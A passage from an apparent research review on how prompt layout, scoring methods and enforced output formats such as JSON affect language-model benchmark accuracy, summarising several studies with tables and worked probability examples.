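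In the first of two experiments, the models wrote a short essay while following 10 to 160 rules, such as a required first word, an exact number of paragraphs, and words to include or avoid. A program checked every rule. The share of rules followed mostly differed by no more than about 2 percentage points between markdown and plain text prompts, and the format that did better often changed as the number of rules grew. Gemini Flash did 5 points better with markdown at 80 rules, then slightly worse at 120 and 160. The larger Qwen model showed the most consistent difference, doing better with plain text, by almost 5 points at 160 rules.

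No layout helped the models follow very long lists of rules. Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of its essays when given 10 rules, in 24% when given 40, and in none when given 80. Moving the rules from the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, to the user's message changed the share of rules that models followed by up to 9 percentage points. The move helped some models and hurt others, and for most models placement mattered at least as much as markdown.

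Gemini Flash did have one large format effect. With 80 rules, its rate of following them was 11 percentage points lower when they were written as prose than as plain text, and 15 points lower when they were in a table. Many of these responses contained no essay, only what seemed to be the end of the model's private checking of the rules. The layout had somehow triggered a fault in the output, so the lower rates are weak evidence about how well the model understood the rules.

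The second experiment asked for facts from documents of nominally 2,000 to 512,000 tokens. Up to 64,000 tokens, every model answered at least 98% of the questions correctly in every layout. Format could hardly have made a measurable difference there, because the task was too easy. The differences appeared in longer documents:

| Model and nominal length | Markdown | Plain text | Prose | Table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
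| Claude Haiku 4.5, 128,000 tokens | 81.7% | 38.3% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 256,000 | 95.0% | 85.0% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 512,000 | 66.7% | 86.7% | 66.7% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, 256,000 | 90.0% | 95.0% | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, 512,000 | 100.0% | 93.3% | 96.7% | 95.0% |

Each score comes from 20 questions that the model answered three times, so a 5-point difference can come from a single question that it got wrong every time. Gemini's differences are too small to support any conclusion about which layout it handles best. Haiku's 48-point gap equals almost ten of the 20 questions, which is far too large to be chance.

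Haiku did as well with prose, which has no markdown marks, as with tables, so it doesn't seem to need the marks themselves, even though its score fell 43 points when only they were removed. The plain version may have been harder because it consists of thousands of similar short lines, and only an unmarked name shows where each entry begins. Headings and table rows make the grouping visible, and sentences express it through grammar. Sonnet 5 showed a milder version of the same pattern at 256,000 tokens, where plain text scored 8 points below the next-lowest format.

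At 512,000 tokens, Sonnet scored highest with plain text, 20 points above markdown. The main reason seems to be that it declined to answer more often with markdown. In three quarters of its wrong answers with markdown, it said it had insufficient information. Excluding those, it was right about 89% of the time, close to its score with plain text. The layout therefore seems to have affected how often Sonnet answered more than its ability to find the fact. Layout may have had a similar effect on Haiku. When questions contained a false premise, Haiku refused more often with plain text and tables than with markdown and prose, though tables did not hurt its recall of facts.

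Format made almost no difference to two other kinds of error. No model invented an answer in any of 5,760 responses to questions about facts missing from the document. Models agreed with a false statement at most 8% of the time for any combination of model, layout and length.

### Did the longer layouts run out of room?

Most models do worse as a prompt approaches the maximum number of tokens they can process. A longer layout could therefore score worse just because it gets near that limit sooner. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, markdown took 26% more tokens than plain text for the same facts, prose 22% more, and tables 37% more.

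Length can't explain Haiku's result, because Haiku failed with the shortest layout, the plain document (about 94,000 tokens), and did well with the table (about 128,000). Length may have contributed to Sonnet 5's refusals, but it doesn't account for how the layouts ranked at the greatest length. The shortest layout ranked first, but the table, at 512,000 tokens, ranked second, well ahead of prose at 457,000 and markdown at 471,000.

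A stricter test would give every layout the same number of tokens, but the shorter layouts would then need extra facts or meaningless padding. *Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) used padding in a study that also varied the required answer format. It found an average spread of 39.1 points overall and 39.4 among prompts of closely matched length.

### Why there is no best format

No layout was best for every model, which counts against the idea that models simply do best with the layouts that appeared most often in pretraining. Developers train on broadly similar web pages, so if the idea were right, their models should mostly do best with the same layouts. The line break did well with several models, as familiarity would predict, but so did the exclamation mark, and the results for LLaMA-2 and Falcon barely agreed on which of two formats was better.

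The document-type version of the pretraining explanation is compatible with these results, because it allows the same layout to help with one question and hurt with another. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found a similar pattern in four models. A single template was rarely the best or worst for every question, and the interaction between templates and individual questions accounted for 54% of the variability in per-question results. The templates differed in wording as well as layout, so this figure doesn't measure the effect of formatting alone.

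Such interactions can also make the spread understate format sensitivity. If a model answers 70 out of 100 questions correctly in each of two formats, the spread is zero, even if it answers as many as 60 of the questions correctly in only one format. To test the document-type explanation properly, researchers would have to predict a model's preferences from its training corpus before measuring them.

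Post-training may explain some of the disagreement between models. Falcon-7B and its instruction-trained version share the same pretraining, yet they agreed on format pairs only slightly more often than unrelated models did. Sonnet's refusals also look like a result of post-training, though nobody has compared Sonnet with its base model on these questions. Post-training can't be the whole cause of format sensitivity, because LLaMA-2 and Falcon-7B were sensitive without it.

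Two other explanations have a limited role here. Competition between formatting and reasoning concerns answers that must follow a format, and most of these experiments changed only the prompt. Faulty recognition of answers can't explain the 7.5-point median, because Sclar and colleagues obtained it by comparing the probabilities of the valid answers, which doesn't depend on how the model words its reply.

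The evidence suggests that models can use structure and still be sensitive to marks that add nothing to it. Qwen improved when the prompt named the separator, and Haiku recovered facts much better when marks or sentences made the grouping clear. Both results are expected if models use structure and sometimes have trouble finding it. But changes such as using capital letters or omitting a colon also moved accuracy by 10 points or more on some tasks, even though they leave the grouping in a short prompt clear.

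## How much of the measured effect comes from scoring and vague prompts

Changing a prompt's format can change how a model writes a correct answer, and the scoring program may then mark it wrong. A prompt may also leave unclear what kind of reply is expected. Either problem can make accuracy vary between formats even if the model has the knowledge to answer correctly in all of them.

### Two ways to score an answer

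Most multiple-choice tests use one of two scoring methods. In probability scoring, the software compares the next-token probabilities of only the tokens that stand for an option, such as A, B and C, and takes the most probable one as the answer. The model doesn't write a reply. In rule matching, the model writes a reply and a program searches it for certain patterns. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) lists a typical set of rules, one of which accepts a letter at the start of a line if a period follows it.

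Suppose a model has to say which of three metals is liquid at room temperature, and the right answer, mercury, is option B. It gets the question once in plain text and once in markdown, and each time it replies in the style of the prompt. The probabilities here are invented:

```
                             Plain prompt    Markdown prompt
Reply                        B. mercury      **B. mercury**

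Probability of first token
  A                          0.04            0.006
  B                          0.90            0.003
  C                          0.02            0.001
  ** (opens bold type)       0.01            0.970

Probability scoring picks    B               A
Rule matching finds          B               nothing
```

Both replies are right. But after the markdown prompt, almost all the probability goes to the asterisks, and A, B and C are compared on the tiny probabilities that remain. A may score highest only because it is also a common first word. The rules find no answer because the asterisks come before the letter, and most benchmarks would count that as an error. *API Benchmark Scores* avoids this by having a language model read each reply as well, and uses the rules only as a fallback. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via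 Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", which probability scoring counts as A.

Scoring can compare options that the model is very unlikely to write. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a prompt that quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer with a letter. The prompt then asked how many of 100 readers would get the question right and allowed only five numbers as answers. For Qwen3-4B, the most probable next token was a letter on 118 of 120 prompts. The five numbers typically had a combined probability of about one in a quadrillion, but the scoring method still turned their relative probabilities into a forecast.

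Averaged over three Qwen3 models, these forecasts were no better than chance at predicting which questions a reader would get right. They became somewhat informative when the researchers began the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about". The combined probability of the permitted answers is therefore a useful warning sign that researchers can compute without knowing the right answers.

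The median spread that Sclar and colleagues measured with probability scoring may also have come partly from models giving every permitted answer a low probability. Their prompts included solved examples, which probably limited this problem by showing the models what form an answer should take.

Scoring choices can also change which model looks best. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, ranked 11 models on MMLU. Some models moved by up to eight places after changes such as replacing the option letters with rare symbols, or scoring each option's text without showing the model the full list. Ending the prompt with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:" had little effect, and more than 90% of model pairs stayed in the same order.

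### Scoring by meaning

Hua and colleagues tested whether prompt sensitivity would remain if correct answers counted in any form. They ran seven models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Ministral 8B, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates each. They scored most of the answers twice, once in the usual way and once with Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge. The judge received the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and decided whether the reply matched the correct answer.

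On the science test ARC-Challenge, Gemma's accuracy under probability scoring ranged from 25%, no better than guessing among four options, to 90%. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points with probability scoring and 0.5 points with the judge. The paper's range of 17 points for the judged scores can't be right, because twelve scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 can't span more than about 2.5 points, though a range of 1.7 would fit.

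One of the templates may show how the usual scoring went wrong. It told the model to reply "I have chosen option [choice]", so a reply that followed the instruction would begin with "I". Scoring software usually compares the probabilities of the option labels directly after the prompt. If it did so here, it was comparing tokens that didn't belong at the start of the reply.

The ranking of the models also became more stable. Hua and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two templates put the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. These are the averages over all pairs of templates, with the same models in both columns:

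| Benchmark | Models compared | Usual scoring | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 open models | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 4 open models | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 4 open models | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | Llama and 3 commercial models | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH (competition problems) | all 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

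On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions for which no rule-based scorer was available, the correlation was 0.81 with the judge scoring answers. The paper's main figure for GPQA Diamond under the judge is 0.90, higher than the one above, but it includes the three commercial models. If those are clearly stronger than the open models, they would rank above them under any template, which would raise the average correlation. The order of the four open models still changed a good deal between templates.

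The MATH result suggests that rule-based scoring is a problem only when the rules are carelessly written. The program for that benchmark simplifies each answer and checks whether it is mathematically equivalent to the correct one, and its scores were as stable as the judge's. Greater robustness in newer models doesn't seem to be the explanation either, since judging by meaning reduced the standard deviation of Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model, from 14.1 points to 1.8.

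A judge is itself a language model and can make mistakes. When Gemini judged its own answers on ARC-Challenge, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.0 points across templates, compared with 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini judged them. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two models choose the better of two responses, using two judging prompts with the same meaning. One model reached the same majority verdict under both prompts on only eight of ten questions, and the other on only seven, but ten questions is a very small sample. The judge in Hua and colleagues' study was probably more reliable, because checking an answer against a reference is easier than choosing the better response. It agreed closely with human raters overall, though less closely on NarrativeQA, where the raters also disagreed more with one another.

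### The sensitivity that remains

The human ratings also show that average scores can hide changes in correctness on individual questions. For each benchmark, three students rated one model's answers to 50 questions under all twelve templates. Overall, correctness was the same under every template for 73% of the questions. The share was 88% on SimpleQA and 86% on ARC-Challenge, but only 52% on the hard questions in GPQA Diamond.

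Hua and colleagues take the ratings as evidence that templates have minimal impact on correctness. That seems fair for easy questions but too strong for hard ones. With twelve templates, an answer has many chances to change, and a single deviation breaks perfect agreement. But the models always chose the most probable token, so random sampling didn't cause the changes. Perhaps several options were nearly tied on the hard questions. On MATH, where the figure was 68%, the solved examples also changed from template to template, so wording and layout can't account for the whole figure.

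The study's conclusion is about prompts in general, but its templates mostly varied the wording of the instruction, the option labels and the requested form of the reply. The only markdown was a bold heading in three of the twelve MATH templates. The results show that scoring can create a large false effect, but not how large the true effect of headings, bullets or tables is.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, found that some sensitivity remains in stronger models. They changed the prompts of six multiple-choice benchmarks in several ways and recorded the largest loss of accuracy from each group of changes:

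| Model | Padding with spaces, quotation marks or line breaks | Typing errors and other changes to words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.9 points | 6.5 points |
| GPT-5 | 0.8 | 9.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.7 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6 | 9.4 |

Padding is a formatting change in the strict sense, and it lowered the two commercial models' scores very little. Typing errors can make a word harder to recognize, so that column is weaker evidence about layout. Both columns probably overstate the typical effect, because they report the worst change in each group and come from single runs. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning. Written reasoning made Claude Opus 4.5 more accurate, but the most harmful changes to words still lowered its score by 2.4 points, compared with 2.8 without written reasoning.

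### When a program can't parse the answer

Mehta examined the scoring problem from another side, by measuring how often a program could extract an answer at all. The study, from July 2026, collected 140,000 replies from four models on seven tasks. Each question came in five versions, which asked for a bare answer, JSON, labeled fields, labeled fields between markers, or reasoning followed by an answer. Whitespace brought all the versions to the same number of characters. For each model, the table shows the gap between the best and the worst version, averaged over the tasks:

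| Model | Gap in accuracy | Gap in share of replies with an extractable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 points | 96.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

Phi-4 is the clearest case. The JSON version included an instruction not to use markdown, but 85.3% of Phi-4's replies began with the row of backticks that opens a markdown code block. The program could extract an answer from only 2.8% of the replies, and Phi-4's accuracy was 0.7%. This failure to follow an instruction would matter to a developer whose software has to read the JSON, but it is almost no evidence of whether Phi-4 could answer the questions correctly.

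Across all combinations of model, task and version, the correlation between accuracy and the share of extractable answers was 0.83. In a regression that controlled for model, task and version, a 10-point increase in the share of extractable answers went with an increase of about 8 points in accuracy. Part of this relation is true by definition, because Mehta counted every unextractable answer as wrong. If a better parser recovered 100 answers and 80 of them were right, accuracy would rise in the same proportion. The regression therefore can't show whether a format also made the models reason worse.

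To find out, someone would have to score the same replies again after removing the backticks. Mehta tried a strict and a lenient parser, but neither recovered most of Phi-4's answers. The study also cut off every reply at 24 tokens, which may have been too short for the prompt that asked for reasoning first. Qwen's result is easier to interpret because its answers were almost always extractable. Its accuracy differed by only 2.4 points between the best and worst prompt versions, possibly because it was by far the largest of the four models.

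### Prompts that leave out the task

Vague prompts can also exaggerate sensitivity. A minimal prompt for classifying film reviews might follow the review with the words "All in all, the film was". A natural continuation is "great" or "a mess", but the software compares the probabilities of "positive" and "negative". An instruction prompt instead names the task and lists the permitted labels.

*Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten minimal prompts with ten instruction prompts on each of seven datasets, using the base and instruction-trained versions of five models. On multiple-choice questions, scores varied by 20 to 30 points across the minimal prompts but by only 2 to 3 points across the instruction prompts. The main benefit of instructions was this stability, since average accuracy was only about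 3 points higher with them.

With minimal prompts, the models assigned extremely low probabilities to both the correct and incorrect labels, from about one in 100,000 down to 10^-31. Probability scoring is least reliable when all the candidate labels are this unlikely. Vague prompts also affected the models' internal activations. Pecher and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the right answer from those activations, and on multiple-choice questions the classifiers did about 10% worse with minimal prompts.

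Instructions sometimes made results worse. On AG News, where models sort news stories by topic, every model did better with the minimal prompts. Some of the smaller or older base models also did worse with instructions on the other classification tasks. With both kinds of prompt, adding two solved examples for each label helped more consistently than instructions did.

Some of the instruction prompts' stability may come from their shared ending rather than from the clearer task. For MMLU and ARC, all ten instruction prompts end with "Answer:", while the minimal prompts have seven different endings, including "Everything points to" and a bare line break. The ending strongly influences the probability of the next token, which is what probability scoring measures. A fairer test would give both sets the same endings.

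Vague prompts can't explain all format sensitivity. Pecher and colleagues changed whole sentences and left smaller changes, such as to single characters, for later work. They also list Sclar and colleagues among those who found large effects with well-specified prompts.

### Facts and opinions

Some researchers give political and moral questionnaires to language models and treat the answers as the models' values. Such questions have no correct answer, so accuracy can't measure format sensitivity. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) instead uses consistency, the share of prompt versions that produce the most common answer to a question. If a model chooses "agree" in eight layouts out of ten, its consistency is 0.8.

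The study, from July 2026, compared three factual tests with three sets of questions about opinions and values. It covered four model families (Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen), and the models always chose from labeled options:

| What changed | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Separators, spacing, capitals and field layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Labels of the options | 0.827 | 0.771 |
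| Wording of the instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 |

Formatting affected answers to both factual and opinion questions more than rewording did, and it affected opinion answers more. A likely reason is that when a model has learned a fact, one option is much more probable than the others, while several answers to an opinion question may be almost equally probable. Kamal and colleagues suggest that the layout or labels may also act as cues about how to respond. Their experiment can't separate these explanations.

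The figures for option order need caution because the paper doesn't say whether the researchers matched the letters to the option texts again after shuffling. If they didn't, a model that always chose the same text would look inconsistent because its letter changed. A consistency of 0.485 on factual questions seems low for models that should answer many of them correctly in any order. The difference between factual and opinion questions also varied by model. For Qwen, the kind of prompt change made the most statistical difference on ARC, a factual test.

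A single answer to an opinion question is therefore weak evidence of a stable trait. But a consistency of 0.743 means that, on average, about three quarters of the layouts led to the same answer, so a model may still have a lasting tendency across many prompts. The consistency score also falls as much for a move from "agree" to "strongly agree" as for a reversal. A study of political leanings should report how far the answers moved as well as how often.

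### What a format study has to control

Researchers can attribute a difference between formats to the model only after ruling out chance and changes in the task or scoring. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends that prompt versions share the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. In a study of layout, the prompts should also state the task and the permitted answers, and they should all end the same way. If the study is testing the ending itself, probability scoring alone is a poor choice.

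Measuring how much answers vary by chance requires running the same prompt several times. In Mehta's data, 42.3% of the question and format combinations produced more than one answer over five runs. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that differences between runs of the same prompt accounted for 34% of the variation in how many ideas models produced, and differences between prompts for 4%. If each prompt had been run once, much of that random variation could have looked like an effect of the prompt.

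Suppose a model changes its answer to 12% of questions when the format changes. If it also changes 9% of its answers on a second run with the same format, only the remaining 3 points are evidence of a format effect. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) uses a similar design for surveys, with ten runs of one prompt alongside 30 versions of it. Comparing formats question by question makes the test more sensitive, because some questions are hard in every format. It also reveals changes that cancel out in an average.

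The score should hardly depend on how the model phrases its answer. Researchers can score the same replies by rule and by meaning, have people check a sample, and report how many answers the scoring program couldn't extract. With probability scoring, they can report the combined probability of the permitted options. If the score gap between two formats disappears when researchers rescore the same replies with a better method, the format changed how the model wrote its answers, not which answers it chose.

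## Experiments that require answers in a fixed format

Programs that use a language model's answers usually need them in a fixed format. A company might have a model read invoices and return each supplier and amount in JSON, so that its accounting software can store them. If the format makes the model less accurate, more errors will end up in the company's records. Since 2024 researchers have disagreed about whether fixed formats reduce accuracy, and about whether the loss comes from asking for the format or from enforcing it.

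### The first study and the reply

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, compared free-text answers with structured answers, which they got by describing the format in the prompt, by turning on JSON mode (an option in commercial interfaces that makes the output valid JSON), or by letting the model answer freely and then asking it to convert the answer. Free text usually did best on reasoning tasks. The gap was largest on Last Letter, a task in which the model joins the last letters of several names. GPT-3.5 scored 57% with free text and less than 2% in JSON mode. In every JSON-mode reply, it put the answer field before the reasoning field, so it gave its answer before working through the problem.

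Models often did better on classification when they gave structured answers. When Gemini 1.5 Flash had to choose among 49 diagnoses, its accuracy was 42% with free text and 85% in JSON mode, perhaps because the format limited it to the permitted options.

The paper concludes that replies that failed to parse were not the main cause of the drops in accuracy, but they may well have been for Claude 3 Haiku. On GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, Haiku scored 86.5% with free text and 23.4% with a JSON schema, which specifies the fields an answer must contain. About 60% of its JSON replies on that test failed to parse. When the prompt asked for JSON without giving a schema, Haiku scored 87%.

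In *Say What You Mean*, a reply from a company that sells software for structured output, Kurt objected that the prompts were unequal. One JSON-mode prompt told Llama 3 8B to use "the tool" without describing a tool, listing any fields or mentioning JSON. Kurt wrote a clearer prompt with a worked example and ran the model with constrained decoding. Accuracy on Last Letter was 77% with the constraint and 73% without it. The gains on GSM8K and on a task about tracking shuffled objects were smaller.

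Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, noticed that the "unstructured" prompts in Kurt's comparison also asked for JSON on GSM8K and Last Letter. Kurt's results therefore show that enforcing JSON did no harm once the prompt had requested it, but not that requesting it was harmless. When Castillo rewrote the unstructured prompts to ask for ordinary text, Llama still did about equally well either way, but GPT-4o-mini did worse with JSON on some tasks. On shuffled objects, it scored 95% with free text and 90% with an enforced JSON schema, and when the prompt included three solved examples, the scores were 93% and 66%. Bad prompts explain much of the original loss, but some of it remained with better prompts.

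### How a constraint changes the next token

At each step, constrained decoding sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and scales up the rest so that they add to 1:

```
P_C(x | text so far) = P(x | text so far) / Z    if the format allows x
                     = 0                         if it does not

Z = total probability of the tokens the format allows
```

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the answer to a word problem is 12. Left alone, the model would probably start by explaining its steps, but the format allows only a number:

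| Next token | Without the constraint | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| "First" | 0.90 | 0 |
| "12" | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| "15" | 0.04 | 0.40 |

Here Z is 0.10, so the constraint multiplies the probability of each number by ten. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, generalize this to prove that a constraint can't lower the probability of the right answer, as long as the format permits that answer. The constraint divides the probability of a complete answer by the product of the Z values at each step, and none of these values is greater than 1.

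The proof assumes that the constraint doesn't change the reasoning before the answer, and it counts a right answer in the wrong format as wrong. The example shows why the first assumption matters. If the model would have reached 12 in 95% of the cases where it began with "First", its accuracy would be 91.5% without the constraint (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.06) and 60% with it. Nguyen and colleagues accept that a constraint can raise or lower accuracy when it also limits the reasoning.

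Constrained decoding can also distort the output because it checks one token at a time. Suppose a model gives two openings, A and B, equal probability. Everything it would write after A is valid, but only 1% of what it would write after B is. Discarding whole invalid answers would leave B with about 1% of the probability. Checking token by token leaves B at 50% and, when the model picks B, forces it into a continuation it would hardly ever have written. Several research groups have built methods to correct this distortion, on the assumption that it causes much of the lost accuracy.

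### Separating the request from the constraint

Lee and colleagues tested that assumption by running the same prompts with and without the constraint. They used six open-weight models and four commercial ones, and asked for JSON, XML, markdown or LaTeX, a markup language for typesetting scientific papers. The tasks were competition mathematics, graduate science questions and logic puzzles, with a separate test of writing. The schema was simple, with one field for reasoning and one for the answer. The table shows changes from free-form accuracy, averaged over tasks, formats and versions of the prompt, with the models' optional thinking phase switched off:

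| Model | Free-form accuracy | Format requested | Format requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1% | −5.8 points | −8.0 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
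| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

For the open-weight models, the fullest version of the request, which included the format's grammar and two examples, lowered scores by 3.9 points on average. Adding the constraint lowered them by another 1.6. Lee and colleagues also found a significant effect in 39 of the 72 combinations of open model, task and format, and in 36 of those the effect was already present with the request alone. For three of the four commercial models, the request did not lower scores on average.

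Enforcement caused the 1.6-point loss but raised the share of valid outputs from 56% to 92%. The scoring did not reflect this gain, because it gave credit for right answers even when the format was broken. Nguyen and colleagues instead counted an answer as an error if it could not be extracted, which probably explains why they found that constraints help. In one of their tests, a second model extracted Last Letter answers from reasoning that was identical in both conditions, and the constraint raised accuracy by about 3 to 6 points. Their constraint also ruled out some answers that could not be right.

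Some effects were much larger than the small average. On mathematics in JSON, the open models lost an average of 6.6 points without the constraint and about 11 with it, and SmolLM3's loss rose from 12 points to 23. GPT-5.4 nano performed well with enforced JSON but lost 59 points on mathematics in enforced XML, where it filled the answer field with placeholders, such as a statement that it would solve the problem by algebra. The older GPT-5 nano lost less than 2 points under the same condition. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the newer model on structured output mostly in JSON, which would make its large loss in XML an effect of post-training.

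*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about whether requesting a format or enforcing it lowers scores. On 200 GSM8K problems, asking three models for JSON had little effect or even improved their scores. Enforcing JSON lowered the score of Qwen3 8B by 1.2 points, gpt-oss-20b by 4.4 and Llama 3.1 8B by 25.3. Qwen3 8B is in both studies, and asking it for JSON hardly affected its score on school arithmetic but lowered it by 9 points on competition mathematics. The studies may therefore disagree about the request because their problems differ in difficulty. The effect of enforcement seems to depend heavily on the model, so an average over six models is of little use for predicting the effect on another.

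Adding a constraint without changing anything else is also hard. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026), a study of tool calls, notes that Lee and colleagues restricted where an answer could end only in the constrained condition. This restriction may account for some of the 1.6 points.

### A prose prompt with the same demands

A prompt that asks for JSON is usually longer than one that asks for a free answer, and it may demand more work. Fan's *Capacity, Not Format* controls for this with a detailed prose prompt. The JSON prompt asked the model to restate the problem, classify it, list the known values, plan an approach, verify each step and check the result. The prose prompt asked for the same things under plain labels. A third prompt just asked the model to think step by step. These are the average scores over three runs on 100 problems from the hardest level of a competition mathematics test:

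| Model | Step by step | Detailed prose | Detailed JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

In prose, the extra demands lowered Haiku's score by 8 points, and putting them in JSON lowered it by another 28. For GPT-4o-mini, the drops were about 9 and 19 points. XML gave similar results to JSON, so the further drop is not specific to JSON's syntax.

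The control matches what is requested in the prompts but not the length of the replies. JSON repeats every field name at every step, and Fan allowed only 2,048 tokens per reply. Haiku hit that limit on 49 of the 100 problems and got 45 of those wrong. Most of its loss came from this limit, since its score rose to 81.7% with 4,096 tokens and to 84.0% with 8,192, less than 5 points below its free-form score.

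GPT-4o-mini never reached the token limit, and raising the limit to 8,192 only increased its score from 34% to 36%. This is the study's best evidence that a format can interfere with solving the problem itself. Fan interprets this as competition for limited capacity, since keeping track of brackets, field order and quotation marks leaves less for the mathematics.

Sonnet's immunity to format is less certain than the table suggests. In a separate experiment, it scored 93% with the same JSON prompt, but 60% and 63% when Fan repeated the test later. Fan attributes the drop to a change in Anthropic's service. Scores with the other prompts were stable, so whatever changed affected the detailed JSON prompt in particular, and a user of the later service would have seen a large format effect.

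Fan uses the length of a model's free-form answers as an independent measure of its spare capacity. On the 77 problems that both Sonnet and Haiku solved, Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens and Haiku 665. Models that needed more tokens for free-form answers tended to lose more accuracy under JSON. This gives the spare-capacity explanation some support, but a model that writes long answers also reaches a token limit sooner, so for Haiku, answer length mostly predicts truncation.

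Fan also tested the larger Claude Opus 4.7, whose score dropped from 96.2% to 91.0% on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The difference of seven problems out of 133 was not statistically significant.

### Why two studies disagree about Claude Haiku 4.5

Haiku did slightly better in JSON than in free form in one study and lost 36 points in the other. Three things differed: the schema, the difficulty of the problems and the space for the answer. Fan's own data separate them fairly well, because another experiment kept the hard problems and varied the schema:

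| Model | Step by step | One reasoning field | List of steps | Full schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 90.3% | 86.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 58.7% | 54.3% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0% | 58.3% | 47.1% | 36.3% |

With a single reasoning field, which is close to what Lee and colleagues used, Haiku 4.5 lost nothing even on the hardest problems, so difficulty alone can't explain the loss. The loss appeared only with the full schema, and most of it went away when Haiku had 8,192 tokens, the same limit that Lee and colleagues set. The two results are compatible because Haiku can reason in JSON but could not fit both a long form and a hard problem into 2,048 tokens.

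A very short schema causes a different problem. When the JSON had room only for the answer, GPT-4o scored 17%. GPT-4o-mini scored 10% when Fan forced it to reply through a function call, a structured request to another program, because it sent the answer with no visible working. GPT-3.5 had failed in the same way in JSON mode two years earlier. These scores show what happens when a format removes the reasoning, and they say little about reasoning inside a format. (Haiku scored almost 90% with the answer-only schema, which is hard to understand unless it ignored the instruction and wrote out its working anyway.)

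The effect of JSON also depends on the subject. In Fan's single-run tests on other topics, JSON raised Haiku's score on law questions by 15 points and lowered it on physics questions by 13. The law version of the schema called for an analysis of each option, which may suit legal questions.

### The finding of no effect in 43 of 48 scenarios

In *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report that the output format had no causal effect on GPT-4o's answers in 43 of 48 scenarios. They asked for JSON, XML or YAML on eight tasks, varied the description of the model's role, and compared accuracy with that of free-text answers.

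Eight tasks and three formats make 24 comparisons. The researchers reached 48 by counting each one twice, at significance thresholds of 5% and 10%. Format had a significant effect in two comparisons at the 5% threshold and three at the 10% threshold. If format made no difference, chance would produce about one at 5% and two or three at 10%. One of the three effects found at 10% was an improvement, from 94% to 98% on Last Letter in YAML.

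GPT-4o therefore shows no sign of a large, general loss in performance under these conditions, which were mild. The schema had only a reasoning field and an answer field, and the model scored between 89% and 99% in free text on four of the eight tasks, so those tasks may have been too easy to reveal a loss that might appear on harder ones. Based on Fan's results, we would expect almost no effect here, because GPT-4o lost nothing with a light schema even on hard mathematics.

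"No causal effect" is also too strong a phrase for a difference that fails a significance test. On a test about running computer systems, accuracy was 25% in free text and 33% in JSON. Yuan and colleagues counted this as no effect because the p-value was 0.179. But an eight-point difference could matter a great deal to a user, and the test was too small to tell whether the difference was real. Using causal inference doesn't change this, because the researchers chose the format themselves and kept the rest of the prompt the same, so an ordinary difference in accuracy was already an estimate of a causal effect.

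Smaller models were less robust, with effects in 7 of 24 comparisons, and on some tasks they produced the requested format less than half the time. OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it answers, was consistently unaffected.

### What recovery shows about reasoning

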